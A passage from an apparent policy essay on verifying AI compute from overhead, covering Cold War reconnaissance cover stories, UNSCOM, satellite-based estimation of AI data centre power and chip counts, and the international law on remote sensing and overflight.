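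The memorandum also contains a second cover story, for use if somebody found a camera. The Air Force had a publicly known reconnaissance satellite called SAMOS. Officials would admit that Discoverer had been testing parts for it, and would say that this flight had carried a SAMOS camera for the first time, to see how the sun affected the mechanism and how radiation affected the film. This would explain the camera without revealing the photography. Until then, they wanted no public link between the two programmes, because it would prompt press speculation and interest from congressional committees.

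They took physical precautions too. Each capsule had plugs that would let it sink after a set time of 2 to 72 hours if nobody picked it up. Film would travel to the Eastman Kodak plant separately from the capsule, because people might notice a large container arriving after every success. The memorandum put the chance of a stranger recovering a capsule at one in three million, based on a study of the Pacific test range, but Venezuelan farm workers found one on land in 1964.

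The exposure of Discoverer, the cover for the Corona spy satellites, caused no diplomatic trouble. The Air Force had dropped the name in 1962, when Washington stopped giving specific purposes for its military launches, and by then many journalists had guessed what the satellites were for. President Clinton declassified Corona in 1995 and released more than 800,000 of its images, which archaeologists and environmental scientists now use.

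This false story did far less damage than the U-2's, partly because of luck but also because the circumstances were much more favourable. A satellite had no pilot to put on trial. Sputnik had already made satellite overflight acceptable, and the Soviet Union was building camera satellites of its own. The Air Force had told the story about its own programme, so no civilian agency had staked its reputation on it. When the story stopped being convincing, officials fell silent, whereas NASA had kept adding details to the U-2 story in May 1960.

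### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) differed from the other cases because its declared job was its real one. The Security Council created it after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. It largely succeeded, and a UN panel concluded in March 1999 that most of Iraq's banned programmes were gone, although it still saw serious gaps, especially on biological weapons.

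The UNSCOM scandal was about intelligence passing from the inspectors to the United States. Nobody could fairly object to American intelligence reaching the inspectors, because UN resolutions explicitly asked governments for this help. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and relied on governments to lend it experts and information. More than 40 countries were helping it, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999).

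Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded transmissions of Saddam Hussein's security services. UNSCOM had asked for this because those services were hiding the weapons programmes, but they also protected Saddam. American officials passed the material about weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that some of this information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes the month before. The Clinton administration confirmed the interception and blamed Iraq for using the same services to hide the weapons programmes and protect Saddam.

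That defence has some merit, because it is hard to listen to a bodyguard talk about hidden missiles without also hearing about the man he guards. But it doesn't work for a separate operation that the Post described on 2 March. In 1996 American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras at Iraqi sites to its headquarters in Baghdad. The Post said they had also hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the interception had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate and that UNSCOM did not know about it.

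The White House spokesman, quoted in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, said that everything the United States had done was meant to help UNSCOM overcome Iraqi concealment, but he would not discuss whether the inspectors had known about it.

Accounts also differed on what the UN's leaders knew. The Post's January story, quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, an advocacy group, said that Secretary-General Kofi Annan had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped American eavesdropping. Annan's spokesman rejected this the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), and objected to "so-called confidants" describing the secretary-general's state of mind. Butler denied that his team had spied or helped anyone to spy. He, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and Annan all said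 they knew nothing about the hidden antennas.

If the inspectors were telling the truth, they were victims of the operation too, but this hardly helped them. Saddam had been calling them CIA agents for years, and Time noted that his protests now "got a boost". Even honest inspectors could no longer prove him wrong, because they might have been carrying somebody else's antenna without knowing it.

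Iraq stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left in December, just before the bombing. The newspaper reports came later, so they did not drive the inspectors out, but they mainly made it harder for UNSCOM to return. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, Butler announced that he would not seek another term, and the UN panel advised using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan from governments. At the end of 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body.

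UN weapons inspectors did not work in Iraq again until November 2002. A review published by the CIA later found that American analysis of Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion was "wide of the mark" and had relied heavily on information from before late 1998. Iraqi obstruction and American bombs were the main reasons for the lack of newer information. But the United States had also damaged the reputation of the inspectors, its best source of information on the ground, apparently to listen to Iraqi army messages.

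### An earthquake network with a military sponsor

The World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network also had two purposes, but its sponsors declared both. It grew out of negotiations on a nuclear test ban. In 1958 Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. Underground tests were the hardest to detect because a small explosion could look much like a small earthquake on the instruments of the time.

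The American government asked a panel of scientists for advice, with Lloyd Berkner, the American IGY delegate, as chairman. In 1959 the panel reported that seismology was too poorly equipped to answer the question and recommended, among other things, giving existing earthquake stations around the world a standard set of modern instruments. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for this under Vela Uniform, a programme for detecting underground explosions. A civilian agency, the US Coast and Geodetic Survey, installed the equipment from 1961. By the end of the decade, about 120 stations in some 60 countries had it.

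Each station received six seismometers. Three recorded fast vibrations and three recorded slow ones, and each set measured movement up and down, north to south, and east to west. An accurate clock marked the time on every record. Using the same equipment at every station solved an old problem. Observatories had previously used whatever instruments they had, so a seismologist comparing a record from Peru with one from Japan could not easily tell whether a difference came from the ground or the equipment.

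Local universities and observatories ran the stations. They sent their records to the United States, which copied and returned them, and anyone could buy copies cheaply.

Scientists could trust these data without trusting the Pentagon. The people at each station operated the instruments themselves and kept the original records. Waves from a large earthquake reach instruments all over the world, so false readings from one station would have disagreed with those from others. Seismologists studying earthquakes and analysts looking for bomb tests also needed exactly the same measurements, a good record of the ground moving, so there was no reason to hide anything extra in the instruments. In Baghdad, by contrast, the hidden antennas collected signals that the inspectors did not need for their camera monitoring.

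The network produced excellent science. Its records showed how the sea floor was moving along the mid-ocean ridges and where it was sinking back into the Earth. In 1968 the Columbia University seismologists Bryan Isacks, Jack Oliver and Lynn Sykes used such evidence to make one of the most influential early cases for plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface consists of large moving plates.

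The network also helped with its intended problem, telling bombs from earthquakes. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong fast waves, the earthquake usually produces much stronger slow waves along the Earth's surface. Researchers could test this difference on many known earthquakes and explosions because all the stations recorded both kinds of wave in the same way. Comparing the two became one of the standard methods for identifying explosions.

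Open data also let outsiders check the sponsor's claims. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Sykes and other seismologists disagreed. The hot rock under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of a blast's energy than the rock under the main Soviet site, so a Soviet bomb looked bigger on distant instruments than an American bomb of the same size. In 1986 the government lowered its estimates of the size of Soviet tests. If the network had been secret, university scientists could not have used its measurements to correct the government.

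However, openness did not get stations into the Soviet Union or China, the places that mattered most. The US Air Force kept a separate, classified network for detecting foreign tests, so the US never had to rely on the open network alone. The 1963 test-ban treaty still exempted underground tests, largely because the negotiators could not agree on inspections. Trusted data made a complete ban easier to verify but did not persuade governments to sign one. When such a ban was finally ready for signature in 1996, it included 170 seismic stations and gave every member state access to the data.

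### Were the covers worth their price?

Defenders of the cover stories can point to the intelligence they made possible. The U-2 flew over the Soviet Union for almost four years and ended the bomber scare. Corona, which operated until 1972, covered more Soviet territory on its first successful flight than all of those U-2 flights put together. By September 1961 its pictures had helped reduce the American estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, far fewer than many officials had feared. If these photographs prevented even part of an arms race, they may have justified an embarrassing week in May 1960 and a ruined summit. Without a cover story, the U-2 programme might also have been impossible, since few governments would have lent their airfields to an aircraft that openly spied on Moscow.

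This argument is convincing for Corona, but for the U-2 it confuses the decision to use a cover story with the decision to stick to it after 1 May 1960. The weather story was useful while the aircraft were flying because it gave the host countries something to say. It never fooled the Soviet government, as the protest note of July 1956 showed. Sticking to it after the flights ended brought in no more photographs. Under Killian and Land's plan, the United States would have had the same four years of intelligence without the humiliation.

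Their plan had a weakness, though. On 7 May Khrushchev had said he was willing to believe that Eisenhower knew nothing about the flight. Eisenhower made it harder for Khrushchev to let the matter drop by accepting responsibility, and an immediate confession might have done the same. Saying nothing might have worked better than lying or confessing, as it seems to have done with satellites.

The Iraqi case is the hardest to defend. The radio interception at least served UNSCOM's work, while the reported antennas put that work at risk to collect unrelated military intelligence. Inspectors also need to be let in and may be refused entry if nobody believes them, whereas a satellite can keep taking photographs after its cover story is no longer believed.

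Exposure also tends to harm organisations other than the intelligence agency responsible. The CIA seems to have understood this when the cover for the Air Force's balloons failed. In February 1956 its deputy director, Charles Cabell, warned the Air Force against launching any more, because the protests would make it harder to get political approval for other flights, which by then included the U-2. NASA had to repair its own reputation after the U-2 affair, and later inspectors faced the suspicion that had fallen on UNSCOM. When Hans Blix brought a new UN team to Baghdad in 2002, he said he would order any intelligence agents off it but could not rule out that it included some.

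## What can satellites establish about an AI data centre?

Satellite images can show where a large AI data centre is, how far construction has progressed and roughly how much power its computers could draw. They do not show which chips are inside or what those chips are computing. Analysts can estimate the number of chips from the power, but only loosely. For one closely studied Chinese site, the top of the estimated range is almost four times the bottom.

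Detailed satellite images are no longer available only to governments. Companies such as Vantor, Airbus and Planet Labs sell images sharp enough to count the fans on a roof, subject to some legal limits. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, buys them for a public database of the largest AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how its analysts turn them into estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) reviews what this kind of analysis can achieve. Its author had helped with Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not fully independent.

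### What an analyst looks for

From above, a data hall, the building that holds the computers, looks like many warehouses: a large rectangle with a flat and often white roof. The equipment outside distinguishes it, because AI chips use a lot of electricity and turn almost all of it into heat. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation together. A building of that size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

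What an analyst can identify in a satellite image depends on its resolution, the width of ground that each pixel covers. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show that builders have cleared land or finished a roof. The Federation of American Scientists says analysts need images at 50 centimetres per pixel or sharper to recognise most of the equipment. To recognise the smallest fans, they need images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel.

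| Feature | What it looks like from above | Resolution needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new buildings | Bare soil, then foundations, then a roof | About 10 m |
| Data hall | The largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm |
| Substation | A grey concrete lot with metal frames, boxes and cables | 50 cm |
| Gas turbines | Large machines in neat rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm |
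| Backup generators | Smaller boxes in rows beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans on top | 50 cm |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of many small fans on top | Under 30 cm |

These are rules of thumb. American substations usually stand in the open, but Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building. Operators in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates may also put them indoors. Some sites get their electricity from a distant power station, and a substation next to a data hall may not supply it.

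Cooling equipment is the most revealing feature. Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with nearly identical three-storey buildings in three zones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) noticed that the northern buildings had far fewer cooling towers than the others. They concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry average power for the same space.

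Satellite images of the foundations, taken before the roof hides them, may show where the builders plan to put the rows of server racks, which gives another rough guide to capacity. An analyst who starts studying a site after construction can often buy these images from an archive, because older images are easier to get than new ones. Prices run from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and a single recent, sharp image can cost several thousand dollars.

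### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's main method is based on cooling. A data centre has to remove the heat its computers produce, and its operator has little reason to pay for much more cooling than that requires. The analysts compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that they could estimate a unit's capacity fairly closely from features visible in an image, such as the number and diameter of its fans and the area it covers.

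One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives the towers a combined cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts each. The analysts could check this figure against a permit document, which lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons a minute, which gives a total of about 212 megawatts.

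Two formulas lead from cooling to power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computers can draw. The cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies, and dividing by the cooling overhead accounts for this extra heat. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the whole site's power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

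The cooling overhead must be between 1 and the peak PUE, which puts the Omaha building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts. A middle value of 1.1 gives about 191 megawatts of IT power and 230 for the whole building.

Epoch AI's analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For the Omaha building, that range would be 137 to 268 megawatts. The error could in principle be larger, because the same cooling unit can have anywhere from half to twice the predicted capacity, depending on how the operator runs it.

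The model has been more accurate than this in practice. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But the analysts had found larger errors at first and adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. The comparison therefore shows that the model fits sites they already understood, and is weaker evidence of its accuracy at unfamiliar ones.

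Misidentifying the type of cooling can distort a power estimate more than miscounting the fans. Epoch AI estimated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin using its model for cooling towers, but the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The analysts caught the error because the figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they might have missed a smaller error.

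Estimates based on cooling equipment varied widely for Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that belonged to Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI used the site's cooling towers and chillers to estimate its power at about 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure of 300 megawatts falls within that range, and the Federation of American Scientists describes the two as in line with each other. But an analyst with only the cooling estimate could not have told a 250-megawatt site from a 450-megawatt one.

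The substations at Colossus allowed a narrower estimate. In July 2024, the local utility published a satellite image marking an existing 8-megawatt substation and a planned 150-megawatt one. Later images showed a third substation about the same size as the planned one, so the federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The inference was correct, but it was a weak test because the utility had already announced in May 2025 that it was building a substation to supply another 150 megawatts.

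The best estimates combine several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six power estimates, some reported directly and others calculated from cooling equipment or chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147. This range is much narrower than the one for Colossus, but outsiders could not count on as many sources in a country that publishes less.

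### From megawatts to chips

The next formula divides the power by what each chip needs:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips, and the IT overhead covers the remaining computer equipment in the hall. For most chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts accounts for 1,740 watts of the hall's IT power.

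It is hard to know which chip to put in the formula. If the owner has not said, Epoch AI assumes that the data centre uses the chips the company was buying a few months before the building opened.

At Horinger, for example, Cottier and Bye found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling and estimated their combined IT power at 286 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then reduces this to about 217 megawatts to allow for empty racks, because reports put occupancy in the area at about 76%. One of the four buildings was not yet running, so the estimate for power in use was 170 megawatts.

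The analysts chose the chip mix using estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. This gave them about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Dividing 170 megawatts by 113,000 chips gives about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment.

They then converted the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. One 910C has about 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, so the 105,000 newer chips equal about 80,000 H100s, and the older ones add a little more. The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

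Much of that uncertainty comes from information that no photograph could supply. Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis, is the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of. According to Epoch's latest totals, it has 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents, about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt as Horinger. If the Horinger buildings held chips as efficient as those, the same 170 megawatts would give about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the published range. Analysts discount this possibility because Huawei makes its own chips and American export controls have held it back, which they know from sources other than satellite images.

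An estimate this loose is still enough to identify large differences between sites. Even at the top of the estimated range, Horinger would have less than a tenth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The images would be much less useful for deciding whether a site was 20% over an agreed limit.

Newer chips also weaken the link between power and computing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that the whole Omaha site now has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. By the third quarter of 2028 it projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents. Power would grow by two thirds, while computing would reach about four and a half times its current level. An observer who measured only the site's power would badly underestimate the growth in computing. An operator who replaced old chips with better ones that drew the same power might change nothing visible.

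### Checking a company's claims

Satellite images are more reliable for tracking construction, because the changes are large and happen in a predictable order. The Federation of American Scientists used them to follow the construction of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each, or 100 megawatts in total.

Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, so that claim was accurate. On 21 April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large areas of bare ground to the east.

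Eighteen days separate that image from the press release, but later images make the claim hard to defend. Workers were still covering the foundation layer in late May and June, and the steel was only nearing completion around August. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but suggests the company was being optimistic or wanted to appear ahead of schedule.

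Khazna also pushed back its opening date. The company first promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening. By April 2025 it was planning to open the first phase in December 2026, which the federation thought fitted the images much better. Ajman shows that outsiders can check a statement about construction for little or no money, though it was an easy case because the company had announced the project and had no strong reason to hide the building.

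xAI ran its Colossus data centre in Memphis partly on gas turbines at the site while the utility was still expanding its supply. The permits under discussion covered 15 turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered aircraft in spring 2025 for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, showed 35. After the photographs and public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. In July it got approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from 19 October showed 12.

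The federation calls the 35 turbines a clear violation of xAI's permits, but local officials said temporary turbines could operate for up to a year without a permit. Environmental lawyers argued that federal air-pollution law did not exempt them. The photographs could show how many turbines there were, but not how many needed permits. An ordinary photograph is also poor evidence of how many were running.

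The aircraft also matters because the people who chartered it were flying in their own country. Without permission, a foreign government could get the same picture only from a satellite. The federation says a satellite image could have supported the same count, which is plausible given that one did so in October.

### Is the site running?

A finished data centre changes much less than one under construction, so it is harder to learn what is happening there. An analyst can tell from cars in the car park that people are at work, but can learn little about the computers from them.

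The Horinger analysts found better signs on the cooling towers. A satellite's sensor records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan appears in a slightly different position in each colour. Cottier and Bye saw these coloured "ghosts" on several fans and concluded that the fans were turning. In another image they saw what looked like water vapour above a tower. These signs helped Epoch AI estimate that the first building was running by June 2025, a second by May 2026 and a third by August 2026.

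Moving fans show that a building is producing heat, but not how much, and a half-empty hall can look the same from above as a full one. This matters because data centres rarely run at full power. Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60% to 80% of capacity, because of maintenance and idle time.

Thermal cameras might help, because they record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. SatVu, a London company, launched one on a satellite called HotSat-1. Before the camera failed, it photographed the heat from a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas. Payload, a space-industry news outlet, reported that investors liked the idea of seeing a data centre start up, perhaps before its owner announced it.

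SatVu launched HotSat-2, which has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, on 30 March 2026. At that resolution, each pixel covers about 12 square metres, so an image might separate a row of cooling units from the hall beside it but would not show individual small fans. The federation thinks useful signs, including heat from roofs, chillers and substations, would probably be visible. According to DataCentreNews UK, SatVu says its images can show whether all or only part of a site is working, and which substations and cooling systems are under load.

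That would improve on counting equipment, since it would help distinguish what an operator has installed from what it is using. But the strongest claims come from the company selling the images. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises monitoring around the clock "regardless of weather", which is hard to accept because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. Estimating power use in megawatts from temperature would also be difficult, because sun and wind change the temperature of a roof, and a cooling tower releases much of its heat as water vapour without becoming very hot itself.

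The picture from Rockdale also suggests that an analyst could not tell from heat alone whether a site was doing AI work, since cryptocurrency mines are full of hot chips too. Thermal imaging seems most likely to help with known sites, by showing when they start up and perhaps when they shut down. Epoch AI already uses thermal pictures from drones for this in some cases, but a drone has to fly low through the airspace of the country it is photographing.

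### What the sceptics got right

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the role of computing power in AI policy, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much power they use.

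The federation agrees that nobody can see the chips, but argues that images are still useful for checking construction and broadly estimating capacity. Epoch AI's work is a better answer to Heim and Pilz on power. Its estimates usually fall within a factor of 1.4, which is rough but enough to tell a 200-megawatt site from a gigawatt one. Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about the number and type of chips. Epoch AI can estimate both, but only by combining the images with sales figures, company statements and assumptions.

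It is also hard to know who uses a site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese data centre with an estimated 221 megawatts of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents, more than Horinger. Its chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The same problem arises in the United States, where AI companies rent computing from firms such as Amazon and Oracle and often keep the details secret.

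The images also do not show what the computers are doing. According to Huawei's documents, its servers at Horinger can both train large models and run them for users. An analyst looking at the roof could not reliably tell which they were doing, or whether the model was dangerous.

Satellite images show even less about some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, which Epoch AI expects to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Still, although Amazon presumably did not choose the design to mislead analysts, a government that wanted to do so could start from something similar.

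The federation warns that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centres, because even a very large one can look like any other industrial building. Epoch AI usually begins with news reports, company announcements or permits. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched the county on Google Earth and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

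Analysts sometimes find sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in New Albany, Ohio, they came across data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But searching a whole country systematically would be much harder, and nobody has yet shown that software can do it reliably. Sites under 100 megawatts are especially easy to miss. Smaller ones may occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and enough of them could add up to significant computing power.

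### How much of the world is on the map?

Coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 sites, all in the United States, when the database opened in November 2025. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, counted more than 60 by July 2026, with about 27% of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites by mid-September, with 44% of the world's AI computing. The total has since risen to 99 sites, which have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of total power, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

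By 3 December Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI made this estimate by comparing the sites in the database with its own estimates of worldwide chip sales, which are also uncertain.

The missing sites are spread unevenly. Liang reported that three of the sites in July's list were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, also counted three Chinese sites when the total was 86. It attributes the small number to what people can verify from open sources and warns against treating the count as a measure of what China is building.

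Epoch AI has searched more thoroughly than these counts suggest, covering China's main data-centre regions and examining several of the leading candidates in detail. Only VNET's campus at Ulanqab and another Huawei site, at Wuhu, seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. If so, the database may already include the largest Chinese sites and be missing mainly smaller ones. But the analysts could compare only the sites they had found.

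China could have many other AI data centres. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, report that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. Horinger and Ulanqab together have an estimated 391 megawatts of IT power. The larger figure covers data centres of every kind, many of which contain few AI chips, so the two are not directly comparable. SemiAnalysis sells its data, so it has an interest in presenting the market as poorly understood. But it found that published estimates of Chinese capacity differed by a factor of 15, which suggests that the basic facts are in doubt.

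This is partly because the American estimates depend heavily on paperwork. A data centre in the United States normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may list every generator and include a plan of the buildings. Permits confirmed the cooling capacity at Omaha. Rules on publishing such documents vary widely between countries, so Epoch AI's accuracy in the United States may not be a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere.

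But China is much less closed than the Soviet Union was in 1955. Huawei publishes descriptions of its servers, and Epoch AI used a local government's announcement to help estimate when the fourth building at Horinger would open.

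## Who could object to overhead observation of AI data centres today?

A government whose AI data centres appear in satellite images has very little legal ground to object. In the 1970s several states asked the United Nations to require consent for pictures taken from space, but they failed. Aircraft do need permission to enter another country's airspace, and American companies have some protection against rivals who photograph their plants from the air.

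Most of the remaining objections are about who gets to see the pictures, since a competitor or an attacker might learn something from them. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three data centres in the Gulf. Over the next five weeks, the main American satellite-image companies restricted pictures of the region, and by April the US government was asking them to. The United States has most of the largest known AI data centres and also licenses many of the companies that photograph them, so it may be better placed to obstruct observation than any government that is only being observed.

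### The demand for consent

Regular public sales of satellite pictures began after 23 July 1972, when NASA launched the first Landsat satellite, then called ERTS-1. It photographed strips of ground 185 kilometres wide and returned to the same place every 18 days. Each pixel was about 80 metres across, so a large data hall would have filled only a few. But the satellite recorded visible and infrared light in separate bands, which helped users map crops, forests and rocks.

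President Nixon had promised the UN in 1969 that the programme would serve the whole world, and the American government sold the pictures to anyone. It openly photographed other countries with a civilian camera while it still would not admit to photographing them with secret ones.

The complaints were mainly economic. Some developing countries feared that a foreign mining company would buy the pictures, learn more about a deposit than the government that owned it, and use that advantage in negotiations. In 1974 Argentina and Brazil proposed a treaty under which states would need consent before surveying another country's natural resources from space. France and the Soviet Union wanted a weaker rule, under which anyone could take the pictures but would need consent to pass on what they revealed about another state's resources.

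The United States opposed both. One Landsat scene could cover parts of several countries, so a government that refused consent might have blocked pictures of its neighbours as well as of its own territory.

In 1978 the Soviet Union and several allies signed a convention in Moscow. It barred them from releasing images sharper than 50 metres of one another's territory without explicit consent. A worldwide rule of that kind would prevent anyone from publishing the free Sentinel-2 images of the data centre in Ajman without such consent.

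The demand for consent faded partly because the countries making it wanted satellite pictures too. Brazil was already receiving Landsat data at its own ground station when it proposed the treaty. In February 1986 France launched SPOT 1, which had a resolution of ten metres, and sold its images around the world. The Soviet Union began selling satellite images the following year. Its objection to spy satellites had similarly weakened once it had its own.

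After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet government at first disclosed very little, but newspapers and television stations outside the country soon had images of the plant from the civilian satellites Landsat and SPOT. Landsat's thermal sensor also showed that the cooling pond had lost the pattern of warm water a working reactor produces, so analysts could tell from heat alone that a large industrial site had shut down. SatVu now offers to do something close to this for data centres.

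### What the 1986 principles cover

The UN General Assembly's *Principles Relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space*, adopted without a vote on 3 December 1986, settled the argument over consent by not requiring it. The observed state has a right to data about its territory as soon as they are produced, "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms". It can ask for consultations, but it cannot stop the operator from selling the same data to others.

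One clause, which reflects the dispute, requires that observation not be "detrimental to the legitimate rights and interests of the sensed State". A government that wanted a legal argument against pictures of its data centres would probably start there, but the argument would be weak because the negotiators considered a right to refuse and rejected it. Lawyers also disagree about whether the principles are binding. General Assembly resolutions are normally only recommendations, but some lawyers think these principles have become customary law.

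A bigger limitation is that the principles define "remote sensing" as observing the Earth for the purpose of "improving natural resources management, land use and the protection of the environment". Negotiators left military uses out. A satellite programme that measured how much farmland and water data centres use would fit this definition, but one that estimated how many chips a rival had would not obviously fit, even if it used identical pictures.

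Because of that difference, an observer running an environmental programme would have to offer its data to the observed state, while one running an intelligence programme would not. But falling outside the definition does not make observation illegal. Such observation has the same legal status as military reconnaissance, which the Outer Space Treaty neither authorised nor prohibited.

China and the United States are also poorly placed to argue that overhead observation should be illegal. American satellites have photographed other countries since 1960, and China recovered its first reconnaissance satellite in 1975. China now has a large fleet called Yaogan ("remote sensing"), which Chinese state media usually describe as serving land surveys, crop estimates and disaster relief. Western analysts regard most of these satellites as military. If China claimed that photographing Horinger required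 its consent, the same rule would require it to get American consent to photograph American bases.

### Aircraft and drones still need permission

None of this applies to aircraft. Under the Chicago Convention, government aircraft and pilotless aircraft need authorisation to fly over another state. Article 36 also lets a state prohibit or regulate cameras on aircraft it has allowed in. The United States would therefore legally need China's permission to inspect Huawei's cooling towers by drone, and China would need American permission to inspect OpenAI's site in Texas.

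States still enforce this rule. In early 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States at about 60,000 feet. Beijing said it was a civilian airship, mainly for weather research, that had blown off course. Washington called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. Beijing's explanation was almost the same as the American one for Genetrix in 1956, and neither was accepted. The American secretary of state cancelled a diplomatic visit over the balloon, although Chinese satellites had passed over the same territory for years without prompting such a response.

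An international monitoring programme that wanted low-level photographs like those from the Memphis flight would therefore need the consent that satellites do without.

### Regulators and competitors

In the United States, a company's right to object depends heavily on who is taking the picture and why. The best-known case in a company's favour began in March 1969, when two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over a plant that the chemical company du Pont was building in Beaumont, Texas. The plant would make methanol by a secret process, and parts of it had no roof yet. The Christophers took sixteen photographs for a client they refused to name. Du Pont argued that a skilled person could work out the process from the photographs.

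In *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), a federal appeals court decided that photographing du Pont's unfinished plant from the air was an improper way to obtain a trade secret under Texas law, even though the photographers had not trespassed, broken a promise or violated any aviation rule. Du Pont had to take reasonable precautions, but the judges did not think it should have to pay for a temporary roof over a building site. The ruling let du Pont's lawsuit go ahead without deciding whether the photographs had revealed du Pont's process.

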